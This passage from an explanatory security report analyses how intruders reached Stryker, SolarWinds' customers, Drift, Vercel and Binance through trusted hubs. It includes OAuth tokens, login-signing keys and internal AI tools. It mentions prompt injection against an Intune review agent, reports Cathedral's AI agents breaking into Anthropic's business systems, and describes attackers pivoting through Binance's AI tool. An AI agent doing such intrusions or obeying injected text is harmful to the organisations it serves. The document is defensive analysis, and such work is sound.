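|---|---|
| One device administrator with no power over accounts or groups | The wipe waits, and the intruder has to deceive or take over an approver |
| One device administrator and one approver | The wipe goes ahead |
| A help desk that can reset both their passwords | The intruder can take over both accounts |
| A Global Administrator who can change the approver group | The intruder can supply the approver |

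If BleepingComputer's source is right, Stryker was in the last row. It isn't publicly known whether the company had turned on Multi Admin Approval, but the setting alone probably wouldn't have stopped a determined intruder with a Global Administrator's powers. It would have forced the intruder to make extra changes, and a log of those changes could have raised an alarm. The condition is hard to meet in full in Intune because approvers must belong to a security group in the directory that the Global Administrator controls.

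CISA's three recommendations are therefore not fully independent, because requiring a second approval depends on keeping roles narrow. Only an account with power over the highest roles can create a Global Administrator, so the first account either had that power already or gave the intruder a way to get it. If the account had been limited to managing devices, with no way to gain that power, the intruder could not have appointed an approver, and a second approval would have been an obstacle.

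Microsoft now also offers an AI agent that helps administrators review these requests, based on information such as the requester's identity risk and the history of similar requests. Microsoft says the agent runs under an Intune administrator's identity. It may detect a suspicious request that a tired person would approve, but it doesn't meet the condition for a second approver if the requester can control the account it runs under. An intruder may also have written the justification attached to a request. If the agent reads that text, it is exposed to prompt injection from the person it is supposed to check.

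## SolarWinds, 2020: a software update that carried an intruder into its customers' networks

Stryker's attackers took over one company's device-management system. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, gained a possible way into the network-management systems of thousands of organisations by tampering with Orion, a product they all used, made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The SVR left most of these organisations alone. As far as investigators know, it used its access to steal emails, documents and software, and destroyed nothing.

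### What Orion could reach

Orion shows engineers whether their servers, workstations and network equipment are working, and lets them reconfigure the equipment. To do this, it needs accounts on the systems it manages. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, CISA's main alert on the attack, explained that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" so that it could monitor many different technologies. Anyone who took over an Orion server could then do whatever those accounts were allowed to do on those systems.

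An Orion server was therefore a hub in its customer's network. SANS (2020), a security training organisation, pointed out that a network management system has to communicate with every device it manages, so filters on that traffic do little to contain an intruder. Many such systems also respond to events automatically, and an intruder can make any change the system can. Customers who used Orion only for monitoring faced less risk, but their servers still held credentials.

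### An altered update with a valid signature

SolarWinds never established how the SVR got into the company's network, but it narrowed the likely methods to exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing a password or tricking an employee. The intruder had access for at least nine months before October 2019. That fits GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, which dates the break-in to January 2019.

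In October 2019 the intruder added harmless code to Orion to test whether it would reach the finished product, and it did. A few months later the intruder began inserting a backdoor, a hidden program that gives remote access. SolarWinds unknowingly shipped the backdoor in the versions of Orion released between March and June 2020.

The intruder planted a tool in SolarWinds' build system, which turns the source code that programmers write into a finished program. The tool inserted the backdoor during the build, leaving the original source code unchanged, and SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificate. Microsoft concluded from the signature that the insertion probably came before the last stages of the build. Neither a programmer's review of the source code nor a customer's check of the signature would have revealed the backdoor.

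The build system was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It produced software in SolarWinds' name for the intruder, who therefore did not need to steal the company's signing key. The signature proved that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that the company's programmers had written everything in it. SolarWinds' chief executive conceded in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021) that code signing had "proven to be inadequate". The modem software that Santamarta examined after the Viasat attack could run a program without checking its signature, but such a check would not have stopped the SolarWinds update.

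Once a customer installed the update, the backdoor did nothing for about 11 days, which made its later activity harder to trace to the update. It then contacted a server that the SVR controlled, using traffic that resembled Orion's own. Most customers' servers got no further instructions, but for a few chosen customers, the reply directed the backdoor to another server, through which the intruder could work inside the customer's network.

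The security firm FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own systems that it had detected in November 2020. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021) that almost 100 people followed every other lead before taking apart the Orion update, which contained 18,000 files. He also said the backdoor looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. Security software on the same machine as Orion was thus within the intruder's reach, much as an alarm inside Viasat's operations segment would have been.

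### The key that signs logins

At FireEye, the intruder first sought keys and tokens so it could log in the way employees did. It then read particular people's email and documents and took tools that FireEye used to test its clients' defences.

The most powerful credential an intruder could take in such a network was the key that signs logins. Many organisations use single sign-on, which lets an employee reach many services through one login system. It works roughly as follows:

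1. An employee opens a cloud service, such as email, and the service redirects the employee to the organisation's own login server.
2. The login server checks the password and any second proof of identity. It then issues a short statement naming the employee and signs the statement with a private key.
3. The email service verifies the signature and admits the employee. It never handles the password.

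Anyone with a copy of the private key can skip the first two steps and sign a statement naming any employee. The email service then accepts the statement without checking a password or a second proof of identity, because it relies on the login server to have done so. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) warned that a thief with this key can impersonate any user the system could authenticate. CISA found that the SVR had used high-level privileges inside victims' networks to impersonate users this way. File storage, travel booking and timecard services also commonly accept such statements.

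Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, each with one account at each of five services that use the company's single sign-on. A thief who steals the signing key can reach all 10,000 accounts without breaking into any of the services, whereas one employee's password gives access to at most five, and a second proof of identity may block even those. The graph therefore has an edge from the key to every account at every service that trusts it.

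Short-lived logins don't help much against a stolen key. Most organisations' signed statements expire after an hour, according to CISA, but the thief can keep signing new ones until the organisation replaces the key. Even that may not be enough, because in some networks the intruder had also attached its own credentials to cloud applications or registered an extra login system as trusted.

People disagreed about whether this was a design flaw. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, a security firm that competes with Microsoft, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the intruder had exploited "architectural limitations" in Microsoft's login software, and that the technique had been public since 2017. NSA did not consider the technique a vulnerability in the design of single sign-on, whose security depends on trust in the organisation's own login components. The two positions are compatible,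 since a system can work as designed and still give one key authority over every account.

A forged login can be detected by a missing record. The login server and the email service both record a genuine login, but only the email service records a forged one. CISA advised organisations to compare the two sets of records. Some of Microsoft's cheaper licences did not log all the relevant activity, so some customers couldn't make a full comparison.

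In some networks, the SVR could do without the signing key. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the intruder had typically obtained an IT administrator's password at the 60 affected customers his company had identified.

### 18,000 customers exposed, fewer than 100 exploited

SolarWinds said that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, and estimated that the intruder had hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. News reports often gave the larger figure as the number of victims. Wales (2021), then CISA's acting director, also distinguished the two groups in Senate testimony, calling the larger one "exposed" and the smaller one "compromised". He said that CISA had confirmed compromises at nine federal agencies and a number of private organisations, mostly in the IT sector.

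These counts cover slightly different groups of victims. SolarWinds counted only customers the intruder reached through Orion, while Wales was describing the SVR's whole campaign, which also used other methods to break in. The nine agencies therefore can't simply be added to SolarWinds' 100 or subtracted from it.

SolarWinds estimated that the intruder exploited fewer than one in 180 of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor. That fraction reflects only the damage actually done. The build system's blast radius includes everything the intruder could have done to each group of customers, including by shipping a different program in the same update.

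| Customers who downloaded an affected version | Could the intruder have read their data? | Could the update have destroyed data? | What the intruder did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never installed it | No | No | Nothing |
| Installed it on a server without internet access | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Installed it on a server with internet access, but the intruder did not choose them | Probably | Yes | Left the backdoor unused |
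| Installed it on a server with internet access, and the intruder chose them (fewer than 100) | Yes | Yes | Went further into many of their networks |

The blast radius depends on the action, $a$ in the earlier formula. Espionage needs a connection to send orders in and bring documents out, but a wiper could have run on a preset date without one. An offline server was therefore within the blast radius for destruction but not for espionage. The committee's chairman, Senator Mark Warner, said the hackers could have carried out "far more destructive operations if they'd wanted to".

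SolarWinds has not published the size of each group, but a rough calculation shows that the intruder's choice must explain much of the gap. If nine in ten of the customers who downloaded the update never installed it or kept the server offline, which is probably an overestimate, the intruder could still reach 1,800 customers, and more than 94% of those escaped further attack. If only half were out of reach, nearly 99% of the other 9,000 escaped.

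Defences deeper inside the customers' networks can't account for this, because SolarWinds based its estimate on how many servers had communicated with the intruder. A customer who fought the intruder off after that contact would still be among the 100. The company worked from a sample of internet traffic data and stood to benefit from a low number. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion, and SolarWinds described its estimate as consistent with those of US government bodies and other researchers. Kurtz also testified that the intruder had activated its backdoors selectively.

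Even customers whom the SVR ignored had a lot of work to do. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to take affected Orion servers offline, and within 72 hours every agency that had reported an affected server had complied. An organisation that found the backdoor but no further activity could rebuild its server, but CISA told it to first change every credential the server had used. An organisation that found signs of further activity had to assume that the intruder had compromised its whole environment.

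### Customers whose defences worked

The best evidence of a boundary that held comes from networks that blocked outgoing traffic. Ramakrishna testified that the backdoor worked only if Orion had internet access, which Orion does not need to operate. When Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether a firewall would have stopped the attack, CISA (2021) agreed that blocking all outgoing connections to the internet would have neutralised the malware. It had seen networks set up this way block the backdoor's attempts to connect and suffer no further exploitation.

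CISA's observation is stronger evidence than the survival of Viasat's government customers, because the SolarWinds malware tested the boundary. But the observation doesn't show how many intrusions the firewalls prevented, since the SVR would probably have ignored most of those networks anyway.

Blocking the hub's traffic to the internet removes an outsider's path for giving it orders but leaves its authority over its devices intact. This is consistent with the warning from SANS that filters do little to contain a management system, because SANS was writing about traffic to the managed devices, which the system needs in order to work. CISA cautioned that some agencies may be unable to block everything and that the measure doesn't stop every kind of intrusion. It would do little against someone who had already entered the network another way.

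Wyden told the hearing that the Internal Revenue Service, which is part of the US Treasury, had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement Following Treasury and IRS Briefing on SolarWinds Hack*, the IRS reported no evidence of a compromise, while Treasury staff described a serious breach of the department that began in July 2020. The isolated server may explain the difference, but the SVR may also have cared more about the Treasury's email than about tax records.

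Fidelis Security was one of two security companies that described near misses. It had installed the altered Orion software on a test machine but found no sign that the intruder had moved to the next stage. Fidelis believed the machine was too isolated and too rarely switched on to be useful to the intruder. CRN's *Fidelis Targeted By SolarWinds Hackers After Installing Orion* adds that Fidelis did not manage its corporate systems with Orion, so this copy probably had little authority over other systems.

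Palo Alto Networks came closer to a serious breach. Someone tried to download an attack tool onto one of its Orion servers, and the company says that its own security product blocked the attempt. The company was advertising that product, but the account is plausible. Its staff then isolated the server and updated the company's products to recognise signs of the same attack at its customers. But they thought the attempt was a one-off, and connected it to the Orion update only after learning of the SolarWinds compromise on 13 December.

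There seems to be no comparable case in which restricted accounts stopped the intruder. CISA recommended giving Orion's accounts the least privilege their work required, and giving on-premises Orion servers no cloud accounts. Both measures should help, because an intruder on a server without authority over the login system needs another route to the signing key. But this is reasoning from how the systems are designed, and the public record of this attack doesn't show whether the measures would have worked.

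### Victims with no direct link to SolarWinds

Removing Orion from every network would not have ended the campaign. Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021) reported that Wales told the Wall Street Journal about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. A CISA spokesperson told SecurityWeek that "significant numbers" of both government and private victims had no direct connection. Some of these victims may still have been connected indirectly, for example through a supplier that used Orion.

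In some of these cases, the intruder had guessed passwords or found poorly protected administrator accounts reachable from the internet. Wales testified that the intruder had access to some victims' Microsoft email before SolarWinds delivered the backdoor to anyone. SolarWinds liked to cite such facts because they suggested that it was one target among many, but the facts came from CISA.

The 30% figure also shows that an organisation could have vetted every software update perfectly and still lost control of its accounts, which the public debate about updates tended to miss. CISA investigated misuse of signed logins at organisations where it had found no compromised Orion server. An intruder who obtained the signing key could use it to take over accounts, however they had first entered the network.

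### Reach through inherited trust

Viasat's and Stryker's attackers sent orders through systems that already commanded the machines they attacked. SolarWinds had no such authority over its customers. Its staff could not log in to a federal agency's servers, and each customer decided whether to install an update. The intruder relied instead on trust already in place at each step. Customers installed the update because they trusted SolarWinds' signature. Their devices accepted Orion's accounts, which gave the update broad authority. Where the intruder got the login server's signing key, cloud services accepted the server's signature and admitted the intruder as an employee.

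A customer that mapped only its own accounts and machines would have missed the start of this path. The map needs an edge from SolarWinds' build system to the customer's Orion server, because anyone who controlled the build could run code on that server. The customer could not inspect the build system or revoke anyone's access to it. It could only limit what Orion could do after an update, or delay the update. Delaying would also have held back security fixes, and a few weeks' wait would not have exposed this backdoor, which went unnoticed for months.

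An AI agent has the same kind of connection to any company that maintains a tool it uses. If the agent's owner accepts the tool's updates automatically, an intruder at that company can act with whatever authority the owner gave the tool. Intruders later stole OAuth tokens from AI tools at Salesloft Drift and elsewhere. Those tokens give narrower access than a login-signing key because each has a stated scope.

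SolarWinds now runs each software build in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid a mismatch. This works only if control of one environment gives no authority over the others, the same condition that applies to a second approver in Intune. The comparison would not catch a malicious change to the source code, because all three environments would build it identically. The comparison itself also needs protection, since an intruder who controlled it could approve an altered build.

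## Salesloft Drift and Vercel, 2025–2026: AI tools that held other companies' access tokens

SolarWinds' customers ran Orion on their own servers, which they could unplug. A company that uses an online AI assistant often installs nothing and instead gives the supplier OAuth tokens for its email, files or customer records, which the supplier keeps on its own systems. In 2025 and 2026, intruders stole such tokens from two suppliers, Salesloft and Context.ai, and used them to get into the accounts of the companies that had granted them.

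### How an AI tool becomes a hub

Connecting a tool takes an employee a minute or two, and generally works like this:

1. The employee presses a "connect" button in the AI tool. The tool redirects the employee to the service that holds the data, such as Google Workspace (Google's email and file storage for companies) or Salesforce (a widely used database of customers and sales).
2. The service asks the employee to log in and lists the permissions the tool has requested, for example to read all of the employee's email.
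3. If the employee agrees, the service issues two tokens to the tool. The access token opens the data and usually expires within hours. The refresh token lets the tool obtain new access tokens, often for months, without asking the employee again.
4. The supplier stores the tokens, because the tool has to keep working when the employee is away.

The refresh token is especially useful to a thief. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that this kind of access doesn't need the user's password, survives a password change and is rarely reviewed after the first approval. Resetting everyone's password after a break-in may therefore leave the thief's access intact.

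Suppose 700 companies each connect the same supplier's AI tool to three services. Each company has given the supplier only three connections to its data, but the supplier now holds tokens for 2,100. No client planned this concentration of access, and none can see its full size. The other 699 clients don't increase what a thief could do to any one company, but they make the supplier a more attractive target, which makes an attack more likely.

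AI tools tend to accumulate this access because they are more useful with more of it. An assistant drafting a reply to a customer does better if it can read the earlier emails, the contract and the sales record. Banning such tools may not help much. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* warns that refusing staff requests for AI agents produces "shadow adoption", which the company can't monitor and usually can't switch off. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in companies approving them. Still, the token that led an intruder to Vercel came from a self-service consumer product that an employee can sign up for without asking anyone.

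### Drift: one supplier, more than 700 organisations

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies use to find and follow up with potential customers. Many clients had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, according to Salesloft findings reported by The Hacker News (2025). The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, then later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that clients had granted. Salesloft did not say how the intruder got into the GitHub account, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

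*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat analysts, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The intruder used the tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce databases, including customer accounts and support cases. Larsen told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations and that the intruder had automated the theft. If the intruder reached all of them in those 11 days, the average was over 60 organisations a day.

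Other counts were much lower. Salesforce reported a "small number of customers", and in September The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. That figure is a minimum for the actual damage, since it leaves out companies that hadn't noticed or chose not to say. The blast radius may have exceeded 700 companies. Tyler McLellan, another of the Google analysts, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. If so, no effective boundary separated one client's tokens from another's.

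The intruder then searched the stolen records for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores large business datasets. Larsen and colleagues judged that finding credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. Support cases may contain them because a customer asking for help may paste in a password or key.

A token's scope therefore offers less protection than it seems to. It limits which kinds of record an application may read, but those records can contain keys and passwords that people have typed into them. A client that relied on Drift's listed permissions would have underestimated its blast radius. In late August, Google's incident-response firm Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations, but it was early to judge, because a stolen key keeps working until it expires or its owner replaces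 it.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, two days after publishing its report, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for the Drift Email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

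According to Google, the stolen Drift Email tokens gave access only to the accounts that users had specifically connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. If five of a company's 2,000 employees had connected their mail, the intruder could have read five mailboxes, whereas the login-signing key that the SVR stole in some networks after the SolarWinds attack would have opened all 2,000. Google runs the mail service and had reason to reassure its customers, but its statement matches how such tokens normally work. A tool that an administrator has authorised to read every mailbox in a company would not have this limit.

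Another boundary may have protected Salesloft's own product. Investigators found signs that the intruder had explored its environment between March and June, but nothing beyond limited reconnaissance. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reported that Salesloft later asked Mandiant to verify the separation between the Drift and Salesloft environments. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft's connection to Salesforce came back on 7 September. The public findings don't show whether a barrier stopped the intruder or whether the intruder was simply more interested in Drift's tokens.

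### What the mass revocation ended

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped at that point. No client had to act first, which is an advantage of having one supplier hold all the tokens.

The revocation may have come too late to prevent much, since the last thefts that Google dated were on 18 August. It also couldn't recover copied data, so clients still had to search their records for exposed credentials and replace each one. The intruder had deleted its export jobs to hide the activity, but the logs survived and helped clients work out what it had taken.

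Salesforce's action covered only Salesforce, and Google revoked the Drift Email tokens separately after its investigation found that the intruder was using them. Shutting off an AI tool that connects to ten services may therefore require ten revocations, and the supplier has to know which tokens it has lost.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

Context.ai, which supplies AI agents to companies, did not know what it had lost. One of its users was an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses. Vercel (2026) disclosed on 19 April that an intruder had used the employee's connection to Context.ai to reach Vercel's internal systems.

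Around February 2026, malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole login details, according to Trend Micro. The employee had reportedly downloaded scripts for cheating in the video game Roblox. In March the intruder used the login details to enter Context.ai's cloud environment and took OAuth tokens granted by users of its consumer product. One token came from a Vercel employee who had connected a company Google Workspace account, and the intruder used it to take over that account. From there the intruder got into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems, and read Vercel customers' settings.

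Vercel has not explained exactly how the intruder got from the Google account to the internal systems. Trend Micro suggests the intruder may have used single sign-on, credentials found in the employee's mail or files, or another connected tool. According to Field Effect's *Vercel confirms supply-chain breach linked to third-party AI tool* (2026), the intruder used valid OAuth permissions and did not exploit a flaw in Vercel's platform. The affected customers had no dealings with Context.ai, just as some SolarWinds victims had never thought about who could reach the company's build system.

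Context.ai noticed the intruder in its cloud environment in March and shut off that access. But it didn't discover that the tokens had been stolen until Vercel investigated, and the intruder apparently remained active inside Vercel into April. Removing an intruder from a hub doesn't revoke the credentials the intruder has already copied. Once Context.ai found the break-in, the safe assumption was that the intruder had copied every token within reach. Vercel said the compromise potentially affected the tool's hundreds of users across many organisations.

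Vercel has not published how many of its own customers were affected. It called them a limited subset, then added a small number of accounts after a wider search of its logs. Trend Micro first reported a 22-month breach that exposed secrets across the whole platform. On 21 April it corrected the length to about two months. It also narrowed the exposure to particular teams, because reading a team's variables required access to that team. If the correction is right, the division between teams also limited the damage, though Vercel's bulletin doesn't describe that boundary. A seller on a criminal forum claimed to have far more, including source code, but nobody has verified the claim.

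Vercel publishes software packages that many other developers build into their own products. The worst outcome would have been similar to the SolarWinds attack, with the intruder altering a package to run code on the systems of many people who weren't Vercel customers. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check its packages and found no tampering. It hasn't said whether the intruder had enough access to alter them.

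Some of the stolen secrets may have been circulating before customers knew about the theft. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that one of their keys had leaked. They said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This single report doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

### Secrets that can be used but not read back

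The intruder read environment variables, which are settings that a hosting platform supplies to a customer's program when the program is built or run. Some are harmless, such as the name of a region, but many are credentials for databases, payment services or AI models. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could keep 500 to 1,500 on the platform.

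Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive". Authorised users could view the value of an ordinary variable at any time, but once a developer had saved a sensitive one, Vercel would still supply its value to the program and would not show it again, even to that developer.

Both groups of variables were probably encrypted. Trend Micro states in places that Vercel stored the ordinary variables unencrypted, but SANS quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that it stores all customer variables "fully encrypted at rest". Rauch's version fits the bulletin, in which the intruder "decrypted" the ordinary variables. Encryption at rest protects data on a stolen disk, but not from an intruder who controls an account for which the system will decrypt it on request. The sensitive setting helped because it removed the option to request decryption.

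Vercel said it had no evidence that the intruder accessed sensitive variables, according to Penligent's *Vercel Security Incident*. The statement has some basis, because Vercel reviewed its logs of variable reads. It is also better evidence that protections worked than the survival of Viasat's government customers, whom the attackers may never have tried to reach. Vercel's intruder was already collecting secrets and presumably wanted the ones customers had chosen to protect. But Vercel has not reported a failed attempt to read them, whereas CISA saw firewalls block the SolarWinds backdoor.

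The protection depends on what else the intruder controls:

| What the intruder controls | Ordinary variable | Sensitive variable |
|---|---|---|
| An account that can only view the project's settings | The intruder can copy the secret | The intruder learns at most that the secret exists |
| An account that can change the project's code | The intruder can copy the secret | The intruder can use the secret through the program, and can probably make the program reveal it |
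| The customer's running program | The intruder can copy the secret | The intruder can copy the secret |

In the graph, a readable database password creates an edge to the database from every account that can view the project's settings. Marking the password as sensitive deletes those edges. The program keeps its edge because it needs the password to work, and anyone who can rewrite the program also keeps an edge.

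If the secret stays hidden, the setting also limits how long an intruder can use it. A thief who copies a password can use it from anywhere until someone changes it, but an intruder who can use it only through the program can no longer do so once the company shuts off access to the program. The same principle would have helped against the forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign. If a login server can sign with its key but can't export the key, an intruder has to stay on the server to forge logins.

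AI suppliers could store clients' tokens in a similar way, in a small, separate service that attaches them to the AI tool's requests without giving them to the tool. An intruder in the rest of the supplier's cloud could still send requests through that service, perhaps enough to export a good deal of data, but couldn't take the tokens and use them elsewhere. The service could also limit how much data each client's connection can export in an hour. None of this would help if an intruder who controlled the supplier's cloud could also control the service.

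At the time of the breach, the sensitive setting was off by default, and developers had to turn it on for each variable. Trend Micro argues that few people use opt-in protections like this. On 21 April it reported that Vercel had made the setting easier to find and manage but had not changed the default. Vercel's bulletin now lists "stronger defaults" for environment variables among its improvements but doesn't specify them. The most useful change would be to protect every new variable unless the developer chooses otherwise, so that forgetting the setting causes some inconvenience rather than exposing a password.

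A new default does not protect secrets that someone has already copied. Vercel told customers to replace every credential they had stored in a variable not marked as sensitive. It also warned that deleting a project or an account was not enough, because a copied database password still works after the project is deleted.

### Stolen tokens and working models

At both Drift and Context.ai, intruders stole tokens without using prompt injection or otherwise manipulating a model. An ordinary program that copied contacts between databases would have exposed its clients in the same way if it had held the same tokens. A model that resisted every injected instruction would not have reduced the blast radius. The two cases therefore provide evidence about how suppliers store authority, but little about how reliably agents handle untrusted text.

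A thief with a token can also do more than someone who tricks the agent. Suppose an AI tool's software lets its agent look up at most 50 customer records a day, while its Salesforce token allows the holder to read all 100,000. Someone who manipulates the agent gets at most 50 records a day, but a thief who uses the token directly with Salesforce bypasses the limit and can export everything. A limit in the agent's software therefore protects only against misuse of the agent. To stop the thief as well, Salesforce would have to enforce the limit, or the token would need a narrower scope. Short-lived tokens would help only if the thief couldn't renew them.

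### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic's business systems

Rauch suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" Vercel's intruder, judging by their speed and knowledge of the platform. In an October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic, the attackers openly used AI agents. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier, said its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT.

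According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said the agents had not reached source code, model weights (the trained parameters of its models) or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how easy the intrusion was. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concludes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. Anthropic also told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked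 Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about how Cathedral carried out and reported the test. Cathedral says it worked within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all its testing and exaggerated the implications for national security.

The intrusion is further evidence that attackers can get around a company's defences through its suppliers. It is weaker evidence about the boundary around the model weights, because Cathedral says it deliberately limited its access, so the agents may have stopped before testing that boundary. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, and the public accounts don't show whether the agents used stored tokens, as the intruders at Drift and Vercel did.

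## Binance, 2026: an internal AI tool on the path to the wallet-signing service

The intruders at Drift and Context.ai stole tokens that AI suppliers were storing for other companies. At Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, attackers instead used the company's own AI tool to get from one employee's computer to two others. Nine days later, on 29 October 2026, they stole about $6.3 billion. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) calls it the largest recorded theft of any kind.

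An exchange holds its customers' digital currency in wallets. Each wallet has a private key, and anyone who can sign a payment with that key can move the money. Customers want quick withdrawals, so exchanges keep some funds in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay out without a person approving each transfer. One of Binance's hot wallets had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions, too many for staff to check by hand. Binance's signing service authorised such payments automatically, which made it a hub with an edge to every wallet it could sign for.

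### From a job interview to the wallets

Hours after the theft, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that an attacker might have used an engineer's laptop to get into a service container and submit unauthorised withdrawals. (A container is a packaged program that runs separately from others on the same servers.) Binance had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. On 3 November it gave a longer account, which Muncaster (2026) quotes in detail in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. That account refers to the three employees involved as Engineers A, B and C.

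Engineer A worked in DevOps, the job of installing and running software, for the wallet team. In June, A clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. By then the attackers had learned A's job and who A's colleagues were, and they could still use that information to choose their next target after losing access to A's accounts.

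Engineer B was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company approached B on a recruitment site. Several interviews followed, including a video call with the supposed chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The interviewers then had B download a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that B's security software didn't detect.

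On 20 October the attackers used B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to take over the computers of A and Engineer C, a programmer on the wallet team. A's computer held a token that let its holder deploy containers (start new programs) on the company's servers.

On 29 October, between 17:15 and 19:56, the attackers logged in to C's computer, deployed a container with A's stolen credentials and ran a script against the signing service. The wallets began paying out at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, five of them had sent the attackers 233 million units of the currency XRP, and other wallets had sent two more currencies. Donnelly estimates that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. If "most" means at least half, Binance was losing more than $150 million a minute. Binance had a better chance of stopping the theft in the nine days after the attackers first used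 the AI tool.

Outsiders can check the amount because the transfers appear on public blockchains. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). Binance's own figure is $6.34 billion. There is no such public record of events inside the company, and the account of them comes almost entirely from Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

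### One AI edge among ordinary ones

With A, B and C standing for the engineers' computers, the October path looks like this:

$$B \xrightarrow{\text{AI tool}} \{A, C\} \xrightarrow{\text{stored token}} \text{container} \longrightarrow \text{signing service} \longrightarrow \text{hot wallets}$$

The table adds the two break-ins that came before it.

| Edge | What the attackers relied on | Kind of edge |
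|---|---|---|
| Outside to A's first computer (June) | A tampered software package | Ordinary, and Binance cut it |
| Outside to B's computer (September) | Malware in a coding test | Ordinary |
| B's computer to A's and C's computers | The internal AI tool | Supplied by the AI tool |
| A's and C's computers to a new container | A's stored deployment permission | Ordinary |
| Container to signing service | The service accepted the script's requests | Ordinary |
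| Signing service to hot wallets | Automatic signing of withdrawals | Ordinary, and necessary for fast withdrawals |

B does not seem to have worked on wallets, so a list of B's own permissions might have contained nothing alarming. The AI tool still put the hot wallets within B's blast radius. It may have done the same for every other employee who used it, though Binance has reported misuse of the tool against only two computers.

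Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the tool gave access to those computers. It may have had permission to run commands on employees' machines, which would make it a hub much like Stryker's device-management system. It may have stored credentials for those machines, as Drift did for its clients. Or it may have passed text from B's computer to AI agents working for A and C, which would be a semantic edge in the terms used earlier. The right repair depends on the route, because a model that resisted every injected instruction would have closed only the third.

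It also isn't clear why the attackers used A's credentials from C's computer. Perhaps C's computer had a network connection that A's lacked, or the attackers wanted to hide where the request came from. If the deployment system required both A's token and a machine like C's, an intruder would normally have had to break into two computers separately. The AI tool would have defeated that safeguard by giving the attackers access to both, as a shared help desk can defeat Multi Admin Approval.

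The deployment permission allowed more than its name suggests. Someone who can start a program on a server can do whatever the server's other systems allow that program to do. Here, they allowed it to request payments, and the signing service carried out the requests. Like SolarWinds' build system, the service was a confused deputy because it put a valid signature on something an intruder had written.

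As with Vercel's sensitive variables, the attackers could apparently use the private keys but not copy them. This gave little protection without a limit on how much the service would sign, because the service could pay out billions and a few minutes of access was enough.

The reported transfers came from hot wallets. Exchanges usually also have "cold" wallets, whose keys they keep offline. None of these reports mentions a loss from a cold wallet or an attempt to reach one.

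### Was the AI tool to blame?

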